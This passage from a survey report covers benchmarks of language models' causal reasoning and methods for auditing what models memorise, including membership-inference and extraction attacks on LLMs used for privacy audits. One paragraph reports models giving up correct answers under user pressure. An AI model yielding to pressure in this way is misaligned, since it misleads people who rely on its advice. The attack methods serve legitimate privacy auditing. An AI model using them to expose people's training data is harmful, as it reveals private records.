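Free software can help with several of the steps. DAGitty, which runs in a web browser, lets users draw a graph and shows which variables they need to adjust for. DoWhy, a Python library that began at Microsoft, takes a graph and data, checks whether the data can answer the question, and estimates the effect. It can also test the estimate, for example by replacing the supposed cause with random numbers, which should make the estimated effect fall to about zero. *A Review of the Role of Causality in Developing Trustworthy AI Systems* (Ganguly, Fazlija and colleagues,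 2023) lists more tools and datasets.

DAGitty and DoWhy are general tools for causal analysis, so an auditor has to connect them to the system under test and decide which paths are unfair. FairHIL, which shows its users a causal graph, is closer to an audit tool. None of these tools can show from the lender's file whether landlords in the North turned away members of group B. The auditor would need housing records or testimony from people who remember it.

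## Experiments on whether language models can reason about causes

Causal graphs can help an auditor find out why a system made a decision. People also ask language models causal questions, such as whether a drug will help them or whether a new law reduced crime. A model can do well on fairness, privacy and robustness and still answer these questions badly. TrustLLM and COMPL-AI have no category for causal reasoning, so most of the evidence comes from separate benchmarks.

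In 2023, most models did little better than guessing on these benchmarks. By 2026, the best ones scored above 90% on several of them. Researchers disagree about how much of the improvement is due to reasoning.

### Three levels of causal question

Most of the benchmarks follow the "ladder of causation", a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Causal Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes its three levels: association (what tends to occur with what), intervention (what happens if someone acts) and counterfactuals (what would have happened if someone had acted differently).

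One hypothetical group of patients can illustrate a question at each level. Suppose 100 patients take a drug and 100 do not, and doctors give the drug mainly to the severely ill.

| Illness | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe | 40 of 80 (50%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| All patients | 58 of 100 (58%) | 72 of 100 (72%) |

One example of an association question is whether patients who took the drug recovered more often than those who did not. The bottom row shows that they recovered less often, at 58% compared with 72%.

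An intervention question is whether more patients would recover if everyone took the drug than if nobody did. The bottom row cannot answer this, because severity affects both who gets the drug and who recovers. If severity is the only such shared cause, the same weighting as in the lender's audit gives the answer. Half of the 200 patients are mildly ill and half severely ill:

Everyone takes it: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.70

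Nobody takes it: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60

The drug therefore raises recovery by 10 percentage points, although it looks harmful overall. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (2025) cites a real case of 700 patients with kidney stones. One treatment succeeded for 73% of patients with large stones and a second for 69%, but the first looked worse overall because doctors had used it on 263 patients with large stones and the second on only 80.

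The table alone does not show which row to trust. The overall figures would be the right ones if doctors had instead chosen at random who got the drug and the rows showed blood pressure after treatment, which the drug might change. To choose correctly, a model has to work out the causal graph.

One counterfactual question is whether a severely ill patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. Of every 100 severely ill patients, 50 would recover if all took the drug and 40 if none did. If the drug never prevents recovery, those 40 are among the 50, so the chance that the patient would have recovered anyway is 40 / 50, or 80%. If the drug helps some people and harms others, the two groups might not overlap at all, and the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 80%. Even a perfect experiment could not determine the exact chance, because nobody can both take the drug and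 not take it.

### CLadder and Corr2Cause

The two best-known benchmarks date from 2023. One of them, CLadder, is a program that writes questions by choosing a question type, a causal graph and some probabilities, calculating the answer, and using templates to turn everything into a short story. It has ten question types across the three levels. Every answer is yes or no, so a model that guesses will score about 50%. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains that a model has to extract the causal structure from the text and then do the calculation.

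The first models tested on CLadder scored only slightly above chance. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, used the program to generate 9,866 new questions and gave them to older and newer OpenAI models. Some of these models can reason at length before they answer, which made a large difference to their scores.

| Model | Score without extended reasoning | Score with it |
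|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | Not available |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | Not available |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, which uses letters instead of stories so that knowing facts about the world doesn't help. One item might describe three variables with no hidden causes, in which A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. The model must decide whether it follows that A directly causes C. It does, because the only causal graph that fits has arrows from A and B to C. If C caused A or B, then A and B would normally correlate too.

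In another item, all three variables might correlate, but A and C become independent once B is known. Three graphs fit this description: A causes B, which causes C; C causes B, which causes A; or B causes both. The claim "A directly causes B" is true in only one of these graphs, so it does not follow from the description.

The benchmark has more than 200,000 items with up to six variables, and the proposed conclusion follows in fewer than one in five. A model that always answered "does not follow" would be right about 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the valid conclusions and is usually right when it calls one valid. On a scale from 0 to 100, GPT-4 scored 29, random guessing scored 20, and the best of the 17 models scored 33.

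Those results are now out of date. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) obtained an F1 score of 66 from OpenAI's o3-mini with a single prompt, and 84 with the task split into four prompts. The four prompts followed a standard algorithm for finding causal graphs: decide which variables are linked, find places where two arrows meet, work out the other arrows, and check the conclusion. The higher score shows that o3-mini could follow the algorithm, but not that it would have chosen it without being told.

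### Benchmarks closer to real advice

CLadder normally supplies the probabilities needed for the answer, and Corr2Cause lists every correlation. People seeking advice are more likely to have a medical report or a spreadsheet, and several newer benchmarks use this kind of material.

*METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests models at all three levels with questions about the same passage, which makes the levels easier to compare. In one passage, a patient's blocked artery goes untreated for four hours and part of the heart muscle dies. The first-level question is what caused the poor blood flow, the second is what would happen if doctors reopened the artery, and the third is whether less muscle would have died if staff had found the blockage at the first screening. Across 4,145 passages, GPT-5 chose the right answer from five options 93% of the time at the first level, 82% at the second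 and 72% at the third. The first level is easier than it sounds because the passage states or implies the cause.

At the higher levels, more of the models' errors were unfaithful to the passage. But some of the decline could come from the answer key, because Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the answers and people checked them, whereas CLadder calculates its answers from a known causal model.

*Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on datasets with more than 500 records each. The 15 kinds of problem include Simpson's paradox. For full marks on that problem, a model must identify the shared cause, compare the subgroups and explain that the overall figures are misleading. The easiest version of the question names the shared cause and includes an instruction to adjust for it, while the hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome.

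Across all 15 problems, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, earned 61% of the marks on the easiest versions and 18% on the hardest, or 33% on the hardest when it could write code to analyse the data. All ten models are now out of date, but the drop in scores matters when people ask models for advice, because people who don't know about confounding will not mention it in their questions.

Current models do much better on *CausalDS*, by Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026). Its software generates new stories with matching tables of imperfect data, and the models write code to analyse the data. The data cannot answer some questions, and the right response is to say so. GPT-6 Astra passed 96% of the tasks with a definite right answer in an exam modelled on real datasets, and 90% in a harder exam.

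All 12 models in the study recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. They differed much more in how well they recognised questions that had no answer. Some models that got nearly every answerable question right declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. The usual mistake involved an instrument, a factor that influences the outcome only through the supposed cause. For example, an irrigation subsidy might affect soil erosion only by encouraging farmers to irrigate. Data on the subsidy can help, but estimating the average effect of irrigation on all farms requires further assumptions.

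Models were also overconfident about their estimates. The ranges they gave should have contained the true value 95% of the time but did so less often. In three-quarters of the misses, the estimate was about right but the range was too narrow.

### Reasoning or recall

A model may answer "Does smoking cause cancer?" correctly because it has read the answer thousands of times. *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference* (2024) describes a 2023 dispute over this possibility. Kıcıman and colleagues found that language models performed well on a range of causal benchmarks. Zečević and colleagues argued that the models were "causal parrots", which succeeded only because their training text stated the causal relations.

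There is good evidence that models remember some of the older test material. *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 could reproduce 61% of the cells in one causal dataset. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) tested whether models could reproduce well-known causal graphs, and concluded that the results cast doubt on benchmarks that use those graphs. But remembering a text does not always help with reasoning about it. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models did no better on items that appear in the Pile, a public collection of training text, than on items that do not.

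As another control, CLadder includes a version that replaces familiar words with invented ones and a version whose causal claims contradict common sense. GPT-4 scored about five points lower on the version with invented words than on common-sense stories. In Clarke and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored between 94% and 95% on every version, so factual knowledge cannot explain its success on CLadder.

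A model can also learn the wording of a benchmark. Jin and colleagues trained a small model, RoBERTa-Large MNLI, on Corr2Cause and got an F1 score of 95. It fell to 55 when they paraphrased the conclusions, and to 68 when they renamed the variables A, B and C to Z, Y and X. Models that follow instructions step by step seem less fragile. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) guided five models through the same standard algorithm without training them on the benchmark, and the improvement held under both kinds of change. *CausalFlip* (2026) has a similar control built in. It includes questions with opposite causal structures, so matching the wording is not enough.

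New questions are the usual protection against memorised answers, but Clarke and colleagues found that a model trained on enough CLadder questions could learn the patterns of the program that generates them. To test how far this could go, they trained a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees. It scored 87% using only features such as the question's length, some of its probabilities, and whether it contained words like "increase".

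Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Removing the background and the causal graph, which a solver should need, lowered the scores of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they removed some or all of the probabilities, which made the answers impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong. They conclude that the models have most likely learned superficial patterns from CLadder data in their training text.

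These tests show that a high CLadder score does not prove causal reasoning, but they are weaker evidence that the models lack it. A good reasoner might also beat chance on the damaged questions, because it could infer something about a missing graph from the remaining probabilities, or the direction of an effect from the story.

Some of Clarke and colleagues' own figures also fit poorly with their explanation. In questions about collider bias, a misleading association caused by selecting cases on a shared effect, CLadder's answer depends only on whether the question contains "not". The random forest got them all right. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 got 59% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 70%, which is surprisingly low if these models had learned the program's patterns. On counterfactual questions in which fixed rules determine the outcome, the random forest scored 49%, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94%.

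Clarke and colleagues also tested the models on *CounterBench* (2025), another set of counterfactual questions. Every OpenAI model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored about 50%. Clarke and colleagues see this as a failure to transfer the skill. But such different models would not normally get the same score, and the study used a one-word prompt, so the format may be partly responsible for the result. The random forest scored 79%, which suggests that CounterBench also contains superficial patterns.

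CausalDS provides better evidence of reasoning. A model has to analyse a new table of data, often to produce a number, so word patterns help it much less. Results stayed stable when Leban and colleagues changed the story and the variable names but kept the underlying problem. The best current models can evidently do a good deal of causal reasoning when given a clear question and the relevant data.

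Knowledge of the world can also interfere with a model's causal reasoning. Du and colleagues gave three older models data on a drink and changed only its name. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the drink as beneficial when it was called "HealthPlus" and harmful when it was called "UltraSugar", regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified it as beneficial every time. The demonstration was small, but a patient asking about a product with a reassuring name could run into the same problem.

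### Whether good scores carry over to use

In practice, the right causal question may not be known yet. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared how models performed when they were given the question and when they weren't. In one set of tasks, the models answered specified causal questions and chose between treatments. In the other, they had to repair a simulated system, such as a greenhouse with falling output. They could run 15 experiments on about 25 controls, some of which only hid the symptoms. A repair counted if it achieved at least 90% of the best available improvement and the model explained the cause well enough.

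| Model | Specified questions and decisions, best setup | Accepted repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | Under 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 77% | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 77% | 32% |

Of these four models, the two that were better at the questions were worse at the repairs. The tasks had different limits on how many steps a model could take, so the difference may not be due to causal skill alone. The GPT-6 models usually tested the right controls but often missed the right dose or combination. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems that had two independent causes. A simple script that tested the controls that were most strongly correlated with output repaired nearly as many systems as the best model did, though it could not explain the causes well.

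Models can also give bad advice by abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees. Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalT5k*, asked models to judge causal claims and then pressured them to change their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 97% to 27%, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 88% to 84%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 62% to 87% because it changed every wrong answer, but it also abandoned a fifth of its right ones, so the rise is not a sign of good judgement.

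In another of their tests, five older models identified the flaw in a causal argument in 77% to 91% of cases. But in about half of all cases, a model identified the flaw and then gave a final answer that ignored it. For example, a model might point out that golfers who use a certain brand of ball are more experienced, then conclude that the ball improves their scores.

Both studies suggest that a model's accuracy on clear, neutral questions does not reliably predict its behaviour in harder conditions. But they only compare results between tests. Neither followed people who acted on a model's causal advice, so they do not show whether higher-scoring models lead to better medical, legal or policy decisions. Chen and colleagues warn against treating success in their simulations as evidence that a model is ready for such work.

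### Causal reasoning as a dimension of trustworthiness

Some of these researchers already present causal reasoning as part of trustworthiness, although their benchmarks are not part of a suite such as TrustLLM. Du and colleagues propose a single measure, "causal reliability", defined as a model's average percentage score across their 15 kinds of problem. This measure would be easy to add to a suite, but an average can hide opposite faults.

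Geng and colleagues recommend a profile with separate scores for accepting valid claims, rejecting invalid ones and resisting pressure, because overall accuracy can hide large differences between them. In their results, Claude Haiku 3.5 was 68% accurate overall, but it rejected 96% of invalid claims and accepted only 40% of valid ones. A doctor who used it to check research would rarely be misled by a bad study but would often miss a good one. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) also sometimes allows "ambiguous" as an answer, which matters when the evidence cannot settle a question.

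A suite that included such scores would need to guard against models scoring well by using learned patterns. Clarke and colleagues suggest keeping both the question-writing program and its output private, or reporting the score of a simple model trained on the public questions. GPT-5.5's 95% on CLadder is much less impressive compared with the random forest's 87% than with the 50% expected from guessing.

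## Experiments on measuring what a model retains of its training data

Tests of what a model remembers from its training need a baseline, as CLadder does. On one popular benchmark, a program that counted words and had no access to the language model beat every published attack. Recent research has therefore concentrated on working out what a model would score if it had memorised nothing.

All 12 models got a perfect score on COMPL-AI's test of whether they recall personal data, so evaluators need a more sensitive test. The tests in this section measure only what a model retains from training, not what its operator does with people's data afterwards.

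### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in a model's training data. Suppose a hospital trains a model on letters to patients of its HIV clinic. Anyone who can show that a particular person's letter was in the training data has learned that person's diagnosis, even if the model never repeats a word of the letter. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) cites recent guidance in which data protection authorities recommend membership inference attacks to assess leakage and to decide whether a trained model is itself personal data.

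An attack gives each record a score. The simplest score is how well the model predicts the text, because models tend to predict text better if they were trained on it. The tester then picks a threshold and classifies every record that scores above it as a member of the training data. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack classifies correctly, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly classifies as members.

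For example, suppose two members score 0.9 and 0.6, and two non-members score 0.7 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.8 flags one member and no non-members. A threshold of 0.5 flags both members and one non-member. The area under the curve (AUC) combines the results for all thresholds into one number, which equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. The member scores higher in three of the four pairs here, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

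The AUC is an average, so it can hide serious harm to a few people. If an attack identifies 1% of members with certainty and guesses about the rest, its AUC is:

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505

The people in the 1% have no privacy left, even though the result looks harmless. Researchers therefore also report the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. For this attack it would be about 1.1%, 11 times what guessing achieves. Baidoo and Diboo (2026), in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs*, go further and argue that the field needs a new standard benchmark with several metrics.

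### Differential privacy and what an audit checks

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect the result of training. A training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set of possible results E:

P(M(D) ∈ E) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ E) + δ

The smaller ε and δ are, the less anyone can learn about a single record from the finished model. Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) explains that few large models have this protection, because it makes them less useful and requires expensive changes to how developers process data.

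An audit runs a membership attack and checks whether its success is compatible with a claimed ε. If coin tosses decided which test records went into the training data, and δ is 0, an attack can be right on average at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time. When ε is 1, that is 73%. Suppose an attack is right about 850 of 1,000 records. The matching value of ε is:

ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73

Even after allowing for luck, the auditor can reject the claim that ε is 1. The claim may be wrong because the developer made a programming error, for instance.

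An audit gives only a lower limit on leakage. If the attack had been right about 500 of the 1,000 records, the model might be private or the attack might be poor. Auditors can also use the method to estimate leakage from models whose developers never promised differential privacy.

Several recent audits report leakage on a different scale, μ. A μ of 0 means that the model leaks nothing about whether a record was in its training data. If μ is 1, determining whether a record was in the training data is at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a random draw came from when their centres are one standard deviation apart, so no attack can have an AUC above 0.76.

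### Three test designs

Testers can collect the scores in three ways, which differ in how much control they need over training.

| Design | What the tester does | Equivalent in medicine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many retrainings ("multi-run") | Trains a new model for each test record, and tosses a coin to decide whether to include that record | A randomised trial | Hundreds or thousands of training runs |
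| One training run ("one-run") | Tosses a coin for each of many records, then trains one model on those selected | A randomised trial whose participants affect one another, as in some vaccine trials | All the records influence the same model |
| No training run ("zero-run") | Takes a finished model and compares known members with known non-members | An observational study | The two groups may differ in other ways |

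Almost no one can retrain a large language model hundreds of times. The developer can do the test with one training run, but only if it plans the test before training starts. Everyone else has to use the zero-run design. Evaluators commonly treat Wikipedia articles from before the model's training cutoff as members and later articles as non-members.

### How a test can find leakage that isn't there

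Suppose 80% of the members in a zero-run test are about old topics, compared with 20% of the non-members. The model predicts texts on old topics more easily, so 70% of them get a high score, compared with 30% of the other texts. These percentages are the same whether or not the model trained on the text, so the model has memorised nothing.

Members with a high score: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

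Non-members with a high score: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

The attack has an apparent advantage of 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24, and an AUC of 0.62 if tied scores count as half. The advantage comes entirely from confounding, because a text's topic affects both its score and its group.

A privacy audit can go wrong in the same way. If the two groups are the same size, an auditor can label every old-topic text a member and every other text a non-member, and be right 80% of the time without using the model. An audit that assumed membership was decided by coin tosses would convert that 80% into an ε of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, even if the model leaked nothing.

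The WikiMIA benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after the start of 2023 as non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how other researchers trained a simple classifier on the word counts of these articles. Without access to the language model, the classifier identified 94.7% of the members at a false-positive rate of 5%, far more than the best attack previously proposed on the benchmark.

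Less obvious differences between training and held-out text can also spoil a test. Developers often remove duplicates from the training data, and a later tester may then remove any held-out text that also appears in training. If two near-copies of a rare document were both in the training data, only one is left, but two in the held-out data both remain because the tester compared them only with the training data. The two sets then contain different mixtures of text. On some test sets cleaned this way, word counts alone were enough to tell training from held-out text with an AUC of up to 0.86.

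### Memorisation as a causal effect

Even and colleagues define memorisation as the effect that including a record in the training data has on the model's score for that record. Each record has two possible scores, Y(1) if the developer includes it and Y(0) if not, and its effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both scores for the same trained model, so the researchers estimate the average effect over a group of records.

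The usual metrics have causal versions. The causal true-positive rate is the share of records that would score above the threshold if they were in the training data, and the causal false-positive rate is the share of the same kind of records that would score above it if they were not. When the model is retrained many times, these equal the ordinary rates, because coin tosses decide which records are included, which makes the included and excluded groups alike.

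With one training run, coin tosses still make the groups alike, but there is interference: including one patient's letter can change the model, and so change its score for another patient's letter. Even and colleagues proved that the estimated average effect is still reliable if training is stable, meaning that replacing one record hardly changes the model's errors elsewhere. For scores between 0 and 1 that depend on how well the model predicts a record, the estimate's error is of the order of:

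√(t/n) + √(ntα²) + √(ntβ²)

Here n is the number of test records, and t is larger if the tester wants more certainty. The first term is ordinary sampling error. α is how much replacing one training record can change the average error on new data, and β is how much it can change the error on any other training record. Both must be much smaller than 1/√n, which is 0.01 for 10,000 test records. α is provably small for some simple models, and for neural networks under certain training conditions. β should be small for a large model that fits its training data almost perfectly.

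A zero-run test is subject to both interference and confounding. To remove the confounding, the tester trains a separate classifier to estimate the propensity score π(x), the probability that record x is a member of the training set given only its contents. The tester then weights each non-member by π(x) / (1 − π(x)).

In the example of old and new topics, suppose there are 100 members and 100 non-members. An old-topic text has a propensity score of 0.8, so each of the 20 old-topic non-members counts four times, or 80 in total. Each of the 80 others has a score of 0.2 and counts a quarter of a time, or 20 in total. The non-members now have the same mixture of topics as the members, and their share of high scores is:

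(80 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.3) / 100 = 0.62

The corrected advantage is 0.62 − 0.62 = 0, which is the right answer.

The correction works only if the classifier captures every difference between the groups that affects the scores. It also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of text found among the members could also have appeared among the non-members. If all the old-topic texts were members, there would be no old-topic non-members to count more heavily. Even with some overlap, a single non-member with a propensity score of 0.99 would count 99 times and could dominate the result. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (2025) points out that an audit without intervention always needs some assumption about the data.

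Even and colleagues tested the correction in settings where they could also get matched non-members, which come from the same source as the members. In one experiment, 90% of the members were clean images and 10% were noisy, while the non-members were 10% clean and 90% noisy. In another, they fine-tuned Pythia-70m, a small open language model, on half the titles of White House press statements from the Biden administration. The non-members were titles from the second Trump administration, and the matched non-members were the other half of the Biden titles.

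| Experiment | AUC without correction | AUC with correction | AUC with matched non-members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuned Pythia-70m | Above 0.95 | About 0.6 | About 0.6 |

In a simulation with differential privacy, the uncorrected attack exceeded the limit that the privacy guarantee sets for any attack, so its result had to be wrong. The corrected result stayed within the limit. The researchers also tested a larger model, Pythia-12b, on six sources of text. For scientific papers and computer code, the members and non-members were very different, and the correction removed most of the apparent memorisation. For Wikipedia and two other sources, the correction had much less effect.

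The matched non-members are the best evidence that the correction works, because they provide the right answer to check the corrected result against. In practice, testers need the correction only when they don't have matched non-members.

### Audits of finished models

Cebere and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Even's, applied the same idea to audits of differential privacy. Their simpler correction subtracts the largest amount that the records alone could have contributed. In the example of old and new topics, that amount is 1.39, so the false finding of 1.39 falls to zero. But one very distinctive kind of record increases the deduction for every record.

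Their other correction treats each guess separately, randomly discarding some correct guesses. It discards them more often when membership is easier to infer from the record alone. If a text has a propensity score of 0.99, a correct guess provides little evidence about the model, so it rarely counts.

The team audited a small model, GPT-2, while it trained repeatedly on the same Wikipedia articles. Another copy of GPT-2 wrote the non-member texts. Six classifiers estimated the propensity scores, giving a range of corrected results.

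| Passes through the training data | Lower limit on μ, no correction | Lower limit on μ, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.725 | 0.172 to 0.211 |
| 75 | 1.399 | 0.498 to 0.577 |
| 150 | 1.856 | 0.670 to 0.758 |

The uncorrected figures are two and a half to four times too high to be valid lower limits. But the corrected limit also rises with training, and because the two sets of texts stayed the same, the rise shows that the model was memorising more and cannot be explained by differences between the sets.

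The method fails when the two groups have too little in common. Earlier research had compared emails from the energy company Enron, which were in a model's training data, with a collection of spam emails. Cebere and colleagues found that a classifier could tell the two apart with an AUC of about 0.98. The corrected limit therefore fell to zero, but this is not evidence that the model retained nothing from the Enron emails.

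Ordinary held-out data can also make an audit misleading. In a collection of wildlife photographs, the official test set was supposed to match the training set, but a classifier distinguished them with an AUC of up to 0.847. The collection also contains sequences of nearly identical photographs. If one photograph of a deer is in the training data and the next is held out, the model may give both a high score, and an audit could find little leakage even though the model had memorised the deer.

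Yang, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Shift-Aware Score Transport for Privacy Auditing Without Retraining* that both these corrections are often too cautious when the groups differ a lot, and sometimes give limits near zero. Their alternative predicts how matched non-members would have scored, then subtracts a margin for the likely error in that prediction.

For a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on scientific papers from February 2023, with papers from February 2026 as non-members, the two versions of the new method gave limits of 1.37 and 1.39, compared with 1.49 for matched papers. For an image classifier and non-members with strongly altered brightness, one version of the method gave a limit of 0.42, compared with a matched limit of 0.76 and an uncorrected limit of 1.51.

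These limits are still below the matched results, but closer to them than the older corrections were. The guarantee holds only if the prediction error is no worse for the real members than in practice tasks built from non-members, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge is hard to check. They also recommend reporting the higher of the two versions' limits, but this gives an auditor two chances to overestimate, and the auditor should allow for that.

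### Benchmarks with matched texts

Other researchers have tried to build benchmarks that need no correction. CheckMIABench uses models whose developers published the training data, its order, and copies of the model saved during training. The researchers take a copy saved partway through training and label the texts it had already been trained on as members and the later texts as non-members. Because the developers shuffled the texts before training, the two groups should be alike.

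To check this, the researchers trained classifiers on the texts alone. The classifiers' AUCs ranged from 0.490 to 0.505, so they could not tell from a text whether it had been in the training data. The researchers then ran six published attacks on Pythia models of five sizes. The attacks' AUCs ranged from 0.487 to 0.513, with a standard error of about 0.013, so no attack did detectably better than guessing. The attacks could still have missed a small amount of leakage.

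*OLMo-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for OLMo 2, another family of models with public training data. It matches members (texts in the training data) and non-members on vocabulary, and on date and quality where possible. Less than 20% of a non-member's 13-token sequences may appear in the training data (a token is a word or part of a word). The benchmark covers early training on web pages and other general text, a middle stage on selected high-quality data, and the final stage that teaches a model to follow instructions.

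Of 18 attacks, the best two had an average AUC of 0.68, and one of those was among the oldest and simplest. The eight attacks that worked reasonably well had an average AUC of 0.86 on purpose-built collections of maths problems, but 0.59 on everything else. On one set of school maths problems with worked solutions, their average was 0.90. Repetition does not explain the difference, because the web pages appeared nine times each in the training data on average but were harder to detect than items from another maths collection, which appeared only 1.5 times.

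A single figure for a whole model could therefore be misleading. If a hospital's letters behaved more like the maths problems than like web pages, an average over all the training data would falsely reassure the hospital's patients.

Shi and colleagues also made a version of the benchmark with unmatched members. Each of the 14 attacks they compared gave a significantly different AUC on at least three of the seven types of data. The largest change for each attack ranged from 0.09 to 0.42. The changes went in both directions, even on the same data. On web pages about mathematics, one attack's AUC rose by 0.29 and another's fell by 0.31. Badly matched data can therefore make leakage look smaller or larger than it is, so testers cannot assume that the true figure is lower.

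### When the attack is too weak

A low score on a clean benchmark may mean that the model has memorised little, or that the attack is poor. The strongest attacks compare a model with many others that the tester has trained on similar data, which is usually too expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models on web text to find out what such attacks could achieve. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

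The strong attack clearly beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model, so bigger models were not always easier to attack. Repeating training data made the attack much more effective, raising the AUC from 0.620 for a model that saw all its data once to 0.744 for an identical model that saw half the data twice.

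These models differ from those in CheckMIABench, so the results are not directly comparable. They do suggest that an AUC near 0.5 from an attack that uses little compute is weak evidence of privacy, and that leakage about a typical web page is modest, at least in models of this size that see each page once.

Fine-tuning is riskier, because a company typically trains an existing model on several passes through a small, possibly private collection. Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026) tested this in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, using 10,000 members and 10,000 matched non-members. On a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, their new attack identified 1,400 members (14.0%) at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, or about ten false alarms. At the same rate, the best earlier attack identified 180 (1.8%). An auditor using the earlier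 attack would have missed most of the leakage.

The fine-tuning method also affects how much a model leaks about its training data. On a collection of news articles, the new attack identified 82.6% of the articles used to fine-tune GPT-2, at a false-positive rate of 1%, when all of the model's parameters were adjusted. It identified only 1.5% when the model was fine-tuned with LoRA, which needs less computation because it trains only a small set of added parameters. For Llama-2, a larger model, the attack identified 99.0% with full fine-tuning and 17.6% with LoRA. LoRA therefore reduced the leakage from both models, but the remaining leakage from Llama-2 would still concern a hospital.

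### Text that a model can reproduce

Another way to detect memorisation is to give a model the start of a training text and see whether it continues word for word. Like a score, this test needs a baseline, because some continuations are easy to predict without having seen the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which a tester pastes in a passage and asks the model to repeat it. A capable model will do this equally well with passages it has never seen.

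In one experiment, the largest OLMo 2 model received the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages from its training data and of matched passages from after its training cutoff. It reproduced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate, measured on the later passages, was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent memorisation could have been ordinary prediction. For the next 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so longer matches are rarer but much stronger evidence of memorisation.

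Cooper and colleagues also tested whole books on Llama 3.1 70B. As a baseline for each, they used a newer book by the same author that could not have been in the model's training data. They first had to remove some quotations from the newer books. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the baseline for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had already memorized.

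By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but it was likely to reproduce only 12.3% of the book word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the rest was so unlikely to appear on any one attempt that extracting it would take longer than the age of the universe, even at a thousand attempts a second. The model showed almost no memorisation of a fourth book, *Killer Instinct*.

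Membership inference and extraction can also give different results for the same text. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues' strong attack rated most likely to be in the training data, 713 were. Extracting even the easiest of these with 90% confidence would have taken about 230,000 attempts. A tester who only looked for repeated text would have reported no problem, although an attacker could often tell which texts were in the training data. COMPL-AI's recall test has this limitation.

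### Why outsiders are worst placed

A regulator or researcher outside the company usually has only the finished model and incomplete knowledge of its training data. Without matched non-members (similar examples known not to be in the training data), their estimate of leakage can be too high or too low. Without similar training data and enough computing power, they cannot run the strongest attacks, which lowers the estimate. These errors will not reliably cancel out, and the outsider cannot tell which is larger.

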